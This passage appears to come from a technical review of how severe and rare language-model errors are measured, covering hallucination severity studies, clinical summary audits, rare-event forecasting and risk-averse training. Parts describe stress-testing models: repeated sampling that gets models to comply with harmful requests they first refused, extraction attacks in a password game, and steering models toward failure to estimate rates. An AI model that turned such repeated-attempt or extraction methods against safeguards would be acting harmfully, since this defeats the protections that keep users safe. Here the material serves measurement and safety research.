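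A similar problem affects comparisons of one model with itself. When Wang increased the number of questions from 4,000 to 10,000, the slope for Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.57 to 0.90, but the cutoff for the unchanged model had also moved from 0.5 to 2.5.

Wang also ran a simpler test, which needs no slope, comparing the number of errors that scored at least 3 in pairs of models with similar error rates. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 58 pairs differed significantly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had error rates of 60.7% and 59.2%, but on about 4,000 questions each, Llama made 39 errors scoring at least 3 and Qwen made 13.

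This is better evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. A developer comparing only the error rates would have almost no reason to prefer either model, even though one gave three times as many answers that the judges considered badly wrong.

### Weak points in the severity scores

All of ERRORQUAKE's results depend on its severity scores, and the judge models agreed only modestly on them. On a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement was 0.37 for a single judge's score and 0.55 for the average of two judges. The three human raters agreed more closely, at 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three.

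The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that judges had scored 2 and found that 33.5% deserved a 0 or 0.5. The share ranged from 15% to 55% across models. Some of these answers were correct but surrounded by caveats, and others used a synonym or rounded a number differently. Wang argues that the harshness isn't specific to certain models. That may be right, because with 20 answers per model, chance could produce about that much spread.

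The number of pairs with clearly different slopes also depends on how the judges' scores are combined. It falls to seven with only the first judge's score and rises to 58 with the lower of the two scores.

The ranking of models by slope also depends on fine distinctions between severity levels that people struggle to make. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep the full scale, but in a pilot study the human rater could reliably distinguish only six of the nine levels.

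Wang's finding that larger models have a relatively higher share of severe fabrications also depends on the cutoff. Among 14 models of one common design, the correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with Wang's usual cutoffs but +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model. Wang interprets the two results as describing different parts of the distribution, because larger models could make fewer moderate errors but have a flatter slope among the worst ones. This is possible, but models of different sizes also had different cutoffs, and after Wang controlled for the error rate, the −0.56 correlation shrank to −0.20 and was no longer significant.

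The larger models made fewer severe errors in absolute terms. Per million questions, Gemma-3-4B made about 63,000 errors with a severity score of at least 3, compared with about 5,800 for Gemma-3-27B. Strangely, the smaller model had the lower overall error rate, at 39% against 63%. If the scores are right, choosing the model with the lower error rate would mean choosing the one with about eleven times as many severe errors.

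The scores for small models may be unreliable, however, because the second judge often failed to return one. For Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers had scores from both judges. When one judge gives 3 and the other gives 2, the final score is 2.5, which is below the threshold for a severe error. If the second score is missing, the final score stays at 3, which could inflate the number of severe errors for small models. Their error rates were also unstable. Gemma-3-4B's was 39% on the smaller set of questions and 56% on the larger one.

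Wang reports using 10,000 questions per model, but also describes five difficulty levels with 100 questions each in eight fields, which makes only 4,000. Several checks, and the counts in the comparison of DeepSeek and Ministral, are also based on about 4,000 questions. The number of pairs with different slopes is nearly the same for the two sets, at 30 and 31 with the judges' scores.

Wang also tested whether a model's errors on easy questions could predict its severe errors on hard ones. The predicted order of the models had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual order, below the 0.75 that Wang had set as the standard for success. Of the 21 predictions, 17 were too low by more than a factor of 1.5, and none was too high. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, an increase that could not be predicted from the easy questions.

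Finally, the scale measures how false an answer is, so it measures harm only indirectly. Law had the mildest errors of the eight fields on average, but a legal error rated mild could still harm a client who acted on it. Raters classified 39% of the high-severity errors as fabrications and none of the low-severity ones. Wang takes this to mean that severe errors are different in kind from mild ones, but the scale reserves its top two levels for fabrications, which explains some of the pattern.

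### An audit of orthodontic advice

In an audit published in September 2026, Allaf and Ozcan sorted the hallucinations in 500 answers about orthodontics, 100 from each of five models, into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers. Clinical errors could change a patient's treatment, operational errors could waste time or money, and epistemic errors make the answer harder to check.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one in the clinical tier.

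| Model | Any hallucination | Any hallucination, without failed lookups | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Most of the difference between the first and last columns comes from citations. Llama averaged 10.8 citations per answer, and a search of two databases found no record of 48.9% of them. Claude averaged 3.0, and 15.8% of them had no record. A model that gives more citations has more chances to get one wrong, even if its clinical advice is no worse.

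The overall rate of 89.8% includes 78 answers that were counted as hallucinated only because a database request failed and the researchers could not check a citation. Leaving those answers out lowers the rate to 74.2%, as in the third column.

The best and worst models differed by 27 percentage points for any hallucination but by only six in the clinical tier, where no two models differed significantly. Both measures rank the models in almost the same order, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that they rank them differently. Claude is best and Llama worst on each, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o swap places. Allaf and Ozcan are right, however, that a buyer could easily read too much into the larger gap.

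Llama had 37% more answers with any hallucination than Claude and 60% more in the clinical tier, so the relative gap did not shrink either. The 60% figure is very uncertain because it compares only 16 errors with 10. Allaf and Ozcan calculate that a real difference of six points had only a 56% chance of reaching significance in a study of this size, so they don't claim that the models are equally safe. In this sample, the average hallucination rate indicated fairly well which model was better, but it was a poor guide to how often any of them gave dangerous advice.

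The 13.0% also comes from a test in which 45 of the 100 questions contained something made up, so it shouldn't be read as the rate in ordinary use. Errors in the clinical tier appeared in 26.7% of answers to these questions and 1.8% of answers to the rest. If only 2% of questions contained something made up, and these two rates stayed the same, the overall figure would be about 2.3%.

Some of this contrast comes from the coding rule, which counted invented protocols, the main category of severe error, only in answers to those 45 questions. The rule would have missed a protocol that a model invented in reply to an ordinary question, so 1.8% may be too low. The five clinical errors in answers to ordinary questions were four wrong numbers and one outdated claim.

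Still, false premises come up in practice, and they can cause errors even when they aren't obvious. In 25 of the questions, the researchers hid the made-up detail in a realistic clinical query. These questions produced clinical errors 24.8% of the time, nearly as often as the 20 questions openly about something fictitious (29.0%).

Severity depended on the type of false premise in the question. When the premise concerned measurements and biomechanics, 70% of answers fell in the clinical tier, compared with none when it concerned cases and landmark studies. This is mostly because the grading scheme placed invented protocols and concepts in the clinical tier and invented studies and people in the epistemic tier.

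The authors made those assignments themselves, after the main analysis. To test how much this mattered, they recalculated the results with five other definitions of the clinical tier. The narrowest counted only invented protocols and gave 11.4%. The widest counted everything except bad citations and gave 43.6%. Most hallucinations were not clinically serious under any of the six definitions, but the serious share varied widely. Adding only invented devices raises it from 13.0% to 24.8%, and one could easily argue that a clinician who tries to use a device that doesn't exist has made a clinical error.

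### Major and minor errors in clinical summaries

Summaries are easier to check than answers to open questions, because a grader can compare each statement with the patient's record. Summarizing is also closer to how hospitals use language models.

The largest study with severity grades is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical notes that language models had written under 18 combinations of prompts and other settings. They classed an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise as minor. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of those were major, so about 0.65% of all sentences contained a major hallucination.

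Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the same two grades at a Japanese hospital. They examined 11 summaries drafted by a commercial AI service and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. Nine of the 11 summaries had at least one error of some kind. The most common hallucination, with 12 cases, was presenting an old result as current, such as an early measure of how much help the patient needed. Five of those 12 were major, compared with five of the six outright fabrications, such as illnesses the patient didn't have.

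Of the 19 hallucinations, 53% were major, compared with 44% in the earlier study. With so few hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 73%, which includes the earlier figure, and it would be wider if it allowed for errors clustering in the same summaries. The criteria also differed slightly. Nakano and Imura counted an error as major if it could cause problems in planning a patient's rehabilitation or handing the patient over to other staff. The errors were in drafts that therapists corrected before use.

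In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. A physician scored each error from 0 (no potential harm) to 7 (potential death).

| Text | Hallucinations | Severe by the study's own grade |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from consultations | 1.47% of sentences | 44% could affect diagnosis or treatment |
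| Rehabilitation discharge summaries | 19 in 11 summaries | 53% could cause problems in managing the patient |
| Emergency visit summaries | 42% of summaries | One hallucination could cause permanent harm |

Errors that could affect treatment are a much wider category than errors that could cause permanent harm, so the last row doesn't show that GPT-4's hallucinations were milder. For example, a wrong follow-up appointment might count as major in the first two studies and score 1 or 2 out of 7 in the third.

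The mean harm score in the emergency study was 0.57, and for hallucinations alone it was 0.42. Like an error rate, such an average hides rare severe errors. Williams and colleagues list 48 hallucinations, one of which scored 6 and accounts for about 30% of their total harm score. GPT-4 had written that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine.

The stroke error also shows how a study's design can create severe errors. The researchers had removed identifying details from the records, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses. These guesses were the most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases, including the stroke error. A hospital using complete records might never see this kind of error, though it might see others.

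In the study, the share of summaries with a hallucination fell from 64% with GPT-3.5 to 42% with the newer GPT-4, the kind of improvement that developers report. But the physician scored only GPT-4's errors for harm, so the results don't show whether severe errors fell too. Scoring GPT-3.5's errors on the same scale would have made that comparison possible.

A severity grade that covers only hallucinations misses omissions, which can also be severe. Two of the three errors that scored 4 or more were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. In the Japanese study, the only omission was major. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

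Asgari and colleagues report that changes to prompts and workflow brought the rate of major errors below published rates for human note-taking. This suggests that such changes can reduce severe errors without a better model.

### Who sets severity, and how well graders agree

In most of these studies, the researchers defined the severity scale themselves. Wang designed the nine levels, and Allaf and Ozcan decided which errors counted as clinical. Allaf and Ozcan say the most important limitation of their work is that no clinician from outside their team rated how serious any individual answer was. Nakano and Imura used a published scale, but they graded the summaries themselves and settled disagreements by discussion, whereas Asgari and colleagues referred disagreements to senior clinicians with more than 20 years of experience.

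Williams and colleagues adapted a scale from a US government agency for healthcare research. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts a method that engineers use to rank the ways a system can fail. The method typically considers how severe each failure is, how likely it is, and how easily someone would notice it. Ease of noticing matters a great deal for hallucinations, because a tenfold overdose that any pharmacist would catch may do less harm than a plausible wrong dose that nobody questions.

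An established scale makes studies easier to compare, but two people may still give the same error different scores. In the study by Williams and colleagues, two reviewers looked for errors and initially agreed 93.6% of the time about hallucinations. Only one physician then scored the harm, so the study can't show whether another would also have given the stroke error a 6.

High agreement between graders can mean less when errors are rare. Allaf and Ozcan had two people code 50 answers for whether they contained an invented protocol. The two agreed on all 50, but only six answers contained one. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge that so few cases are weak evidence that graders would agree on a larger sample.

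Raters seem to agree more when the question is narrow. The two orthodontists reviewed 53 answers that an automatic rule had flagged for unsupported numbers. They agreed every time on whether a number was wrong, and nine were. For five of the remaining answers, they disagreed about whether the number was acceptable or impossible to judge. Most of the rule's flags therefore marked numbers that lacked a source but were not shown to be false.

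Judge models are cheap enough to grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so they are attractive for finding rare errors. Among 100 answers in a pilot for ERRORQUAKE, they caught the only two that a human rated 3 or higher, but wrongly flagged seven others. The counts of two and seven are inferred from the published figures.

False alarms like these can hide a real change in severe errors. Suppose a model makes 10 severe errors in 10,000 answers, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. The judge's count will be about 110. If new training halves the true number to five, the count will fall to about 105, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

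It is just as easy to see a drop in severe errors that did not happen. ERRORQUAKE's judges sometimes marked down correct answers because they contained many caveats. If training made the invented model above write more directly, and the judge's false alarms fell from 1% to 0.8%, the reported number of severe errors would fall from about 110 to 90 even though the model made as many as before. A person could discover this by rechecking every flagged answer, but would also have to check a sample of the passed answers to find severe errors the judge missed.

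## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

The studies that grade severity cover at most about 10,000 answers per model, while people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion answers a day, an error that occurs once in a million answers would occur about 1,000 times daily, but a test of 10,000 answers would have a 99% chance of missing it. Fields such as finance have long estimated the probability of rare events, and several groups have adapted methods from these fields to language models.

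### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model gives n independent answers and none contains a severe error. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives n answers in a test and none contains an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million clean answers.

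If the grader notices only half of the severe errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. A developer who asks 1,000 questions 1,000 times each has a million answers, but if no question fails, up to 0.3% of the questions that users ask could still fail every time.

Estimating a failure rate takes more answers than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes ten million answers to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate. If one model makes one severe error per million answers and another makes two, a test needs about 24 million answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

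### Asking easy questions repeatedly

Even a small test can find failures that a single attempt misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

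A model passes a family on the lenient score if it succeeds at least once. The strict score requires it to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt and passed every family on the lenient score, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a strict score of 92.4%.

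Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who relies on a model to do the same simple job every day.

The exam measures wrong answers, which is close to measuring hallucination, but it doesn't grade their severity. Questions about visual perception produced 73% of the wrong answers. The scores don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the designers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. The exam is also too small to measure very rare failures. By the 3/n rule, a model that passed all 136 families could still fail about 2% of families like them.

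### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

A single safe answer gives little information about how likely the prompt is to cause a failure. One prompt might fail once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, and both would probably pass an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing the failure. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how high that probability will be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment.

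They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher score means a higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect log S(ψ) to be close to a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

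ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 prompts about medicines and calculates each one's probability of producing a tenfold overdose. According to the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. These two points give a value of about −5.68 for a and about −19.52 for b.

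| Number of prompts (n) | Forecast of the highest score, ψ(n) | Overdose probability for that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the developer had taken one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, almost certainly none would have contained an overdose. But the line predicts that a million prompts will include one that produces an overdose in about 6.5% of its answers.

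In their main test, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

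Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a developer can compute without having the model write any answers. This method would suit a factual error that the developer can specify in advance, such as a particular wrong dose, but it would miss the same error in different words and any fabrication nobody had anticipated. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In that test, about three-quarters of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

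### Why a forecast can be wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of this forecast into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + a remainder

T is noise from the test sample. The method assumes that the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts is about a one-in-1,000 prompt, but by chance it could be a one-in-300 or a one-in-10,000 prompt. Even if the true scores lie exactly on a line, this noise tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast somewhat too high. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale.

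C comes from curvature in the true scores. The forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off.

G is the effect of a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test. It always makes the forecast too low. In the overdose example, suppose that one prompt in 5,000 asks about premature babies and that the model gives an overdose in 30% of its answers to such prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Extrapolating the line would still give a highest probability of 6.5% among a million prompts, even though about 200 of those prompts would each have a 30% chance of producing an overdose.

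Drawing test prompts and deployment prompts from different sources adds another error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different extremes. A test set that resembles users' prompts on average is therefore only weak support for a forecast about the worst cases.

They also tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tried eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability of failure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

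Under the decomposition, the forecasts could be low because of upward curvature or because the test missed rare kinds of prompt, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The small size of the tests, only 44 prompts each, may have contributed. In another analysis of similar prompts, where deployments were ten times the size of the test, the average forecast for a small Qwen model was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

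### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's behaviour on common prompts gives no information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula won't improve the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line used for extrapolation.

At each training step, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set and compare it with the highest scores in the stand-in. Training then reduces a weighted sum of squared errors:

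loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

Here j ranks the deployment scores from highest to lowest, and the sum covers the scores too extreme to appear in the test set. The weights wⱼ give equal importance to each tenfold increase in deployment size.

A model could reduce this loss by becoming predictably dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained with one fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks any adjustment to a prompt's score that would raise its risk, and includes a term to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

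The two main tests were a password game and a simulated grid. In the game, a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret from prompts meant to extract it. In the grid, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. Its risk score was how far it fell short of the best possible result. The table gives the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and new grids.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
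|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, with the model unchanged | below 6 | 6 |
| Training the model to fail less | below 6 | 15 |
| Training the model to fail less, then correcting the forecast | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, then correcting the forecast | about 75 | 52 |

A squared error 60 times smaller means a typical error about eight times smaller, and one 14 times smaller means a typical error about four times smaller. In the grid, forecastability training alone did no better than ordinary training to reduce failures. In the password game it did far better, but its main advantage was a more accurate forecast, since both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. Methods that train on CVaR, by contrast, try to lower the tail but not to make it easier to predict.

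These experiments favour the method because the researchers designed both so that the most dangerous kind of case was usually missing from a small test but present in the larger training sets. In the password game, for example, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. Developers can't deliberately include dangerous kinds of question they don't know about.

The method's first training runs on toxic prompts also failed. Forecasts improved and offensive opening words almost disappeared, but the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. The term meant to preserve ordinary behaviour had applied to the first token of the model's reasoning instead of the first token of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

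A gentler version, which keeps the scores closer to their original values, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved results on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

The forecasts depend on each prompt's failure probability, which takes a lot of compute to measure when failures are rare and can take many forms. Importance sampling reduces the compute needed. Researchers build a modified model that fails often, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

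Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance of seeing none. A modified version gives the same dangerous answer half the time, so each dangerous answer gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500 dangerous answers, and 500 × 0.0002/1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. In general, for k sampled answers,

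estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and modified models give answer x, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the modified model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

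A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if it is given the same request many times. Researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, sampling one answer to each request and then 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of requests on the single attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%. Importance sampling matched the rates from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

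An estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a close paraphrase. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of complying with a request about spreading xenophobia, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues therefore combined estimates from many prompts to predict the highest such probability in a new set. The prediction was reliable, but the new set was only a little over twice the size of the original, so this was a much easier test than forecasting for a million users.

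The study also estimated hallucination rates, which makes it one of the few rare-event studies to measure falsehood. The test used 20 leading questions and two small models, and a judge model decided whether each answer contained a hallucination. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but its advantage was smaller than for flattery because hallucinations were much more common on these questions. The study did not grade the hallucinations by severity.

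The estimate can be badly wrong when the modified model fails in different ways from the original. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences compound. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the original model, the answer gets a weight of nearly 14,000, and one such answer can dominate the estimate. If the modified model almost never produces one form of the failure, a sample will probably miss that form.

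In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that Angell and colleagues' method also needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. They instead train the modified model with a signal that rewards getting closer to the failure, and reduce the training pressure when the weights become unstable. On two small models, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from one of the models gave estimates usually within a factor of about 16. A program can check exactly for the kinds of events they tested, such as the appearance of particular tokens, but not for a false medical claim.

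Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing severe failures can itself be dangerous. This is a serious concern when testing an AI agent with access to real systems, but much less so when testing for false statements, which researchers can grade without anyone acting on them.

### Finding the questions that fail

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the questions. They took primary-school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The model answered each version several times, and they counted its most common answer as its final one.

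The errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another, 86% of a Qwen model's errors came from versions with a single cup of water, because the model converted the cup into teaspoons. Sampling more answers and taking the most common one removed the random errors, so the remaining errors were even more concentrated. Having a model answer twice as a safeguard would often miss these errors.

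The method first samples all versions equally and records which names and numbers appear in the errors. It then samples those names and numbers more often, repeats the process, and weights the results to estimate the overall error rate. For one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision.

On one problem, two models had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference that a normal benchmark would miss. The method needs to find some errors first, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where errors were too rare to detect with their budget.

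### What a forecast of severe factual errors would need

Only some of this work measures falsehood, and none of it grades false statements by harm.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Wrong answers to easy questions | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers to easy maths | Yes |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, flattery and hallucinations | In one of three tests |
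| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous instructions and misaligned choices | No |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Leaked passwords, offensive opening words and poor results in a grid | No |
| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | Particular tokens and other properties of the text | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive answers | No |

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting severity, because it estimates the probability that a graded score passes a chosen threshold. The method reaches the threshold in stages. If 10% of prompts pass the first level, 10% of those pass the second, and 5% of those pass the third, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. At each stage, the method generates new prompts near the ones that passed.

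The method needs only a model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it builds prompts from tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in use.

A severity scale for false statements could replace their scores for length and repetition. The stages would work only if prompts that cause moderate errors led towards prompts that cause severe ones, which may not be true of factual errors. Wang tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones, and most of the predictions were too low. A wrong publication date may be unrelated to a wrong dose, in which case the search would need a different signal.

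False alarms by judge models would be an even bigger problem for rare errors than on benchmarks. If an error occurs once in a million answers, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers gives about 100 false alarms for every real error. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it estimates how often the judge flags the original model's answers, including its false alarms. Taking more samples would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for the false alarms.

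Developers would also need to count abstentions and use a representative set of prompts, including rare kinds of questions and the various ways people word them.

Comparing models before and after training requires even more precision. A forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten can show that a deployment is likely to produce a severe error, but not whether new training halved the rate. Kim and colleagues' estimates, with a relative standard error of around 1%, could detect such a change.

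Dosage calculations may be a good place to start. A developer could vary the drug and the patient's weight and kidney function in a question template, calculate the correct dose for each version, and grade each answer by how far it is from that dose. Kim and colleagues' method could then estimate the rate of tenfold overdoses before and after a change in training. The estimate would not cover invented treatments or questions that don't fit the template.

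## Training methods aimed at the worst outputs

Developers can train against rare severe errors directly, either by giving the worst answers more weight or by searching for questions and answers on which the model fails. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly to reduce toxic or harmful text. The closest test on factual errors uses questions about images.

### Averaging only the worst answers

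Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over all answers, while training on CVaR maximizes it over the worst fraction of them, α. For a reward Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the average of Z among answers where Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)

VaR_α(Z), the value at risk, is the highest reward in that fraction. If α is 20%, a fifth of answers score at or below it. Because Z is a reward rather than a loss, a higher CVaR is better.

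Suppose a model answers a question ten times and earns rewards of 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 2 and −12. The average is 5. The worst 20% are the last two answers, and their average, the CVaR, is −5.

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to the gap between its reward and a baseline. When training on the average, the baseline can be the average reward. When training on CVaR, the baseline is the value at risk, which is 2, and answers above it have no effect. The table gives each answer's push, which is its gap divided by the number of answers being averaged (ten for the average, two for CVaR).

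| Reward | Push, training on the average | Push, training on the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (two answers) | +0.4 each | 0 |
| 8 (two answers) | +0.3 each | 0 |
| 7 (two answers) | +0.2 each | 0 |
| 6 (two answers) | +0.1 each | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −12 | −1.7 | −7.0 |

The worst of the ten answers supplies 43% of the training signal when the objective is the average, and all of it when the objective is CVaR. The answer that scored 2 is also among the worst 20%, but it has no effect under CVaR because it lies exactly on the threshold.

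CVaR also doesn't measure the quality of good answers. If the scores of the best eight answers all dropped to 6, the average would fall from 5 to 3.8, but CVaR would still be −5.

The threshold moves as the model learns, which makes CVaR harder to maximize than an average. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) points out that the threshold makes CVaR a non-linear function of the model's probabilities. The usual solution is to treat the threshold as one more quantity to optimize:

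CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) × the average of max(η − Z, 0) ]

Here η is a trial threshold, and max(η − Z, 0) is how far an answer falls short of it. If η is 2, only the worst answer falls short, by 14. The average shortfall over ten answers is then 1.4, and 2 − 1.4/0.2 is −5, the correct CVaR. Setting η to 0 or 7 gives −6, which is lower. The same formula works for costs with the signs reversed, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes that the best threshold is the value at risk.

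### Training on the lowest scores in each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) brought CVaR into RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. At each step, the model completes 128 prompts and a scoring model rates the completions. The first 30 steps train on the whole batch, because a model trained only on its worst completions might never learn what good ones look like. After that, training uses only the lowest-rated completions, and the number used falls steadily to 52 in one task and 26 in another.

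The method ranks completions across the whole batch, with one per prompt, so those it selects will tend to come from the most difficult prompts. It therefore mainly addresses the tail across prompts.

In one task, the model had to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. In the others, it had to continue online comments or web text without using toxic language. The table compares the method with ordinary RLHF on both GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and the much smaller GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of good text, so lower is better.

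| | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, film reviews: reward on all prompts | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| GPT-J, film reviews: reward on the hardest prompts | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-J, film reviews: perplexity | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2, web text: reward on all prompts | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-2, web text: reward on the hardest prompts | 2.44 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2, web text: perplexity | 147.3 | 155.2 |

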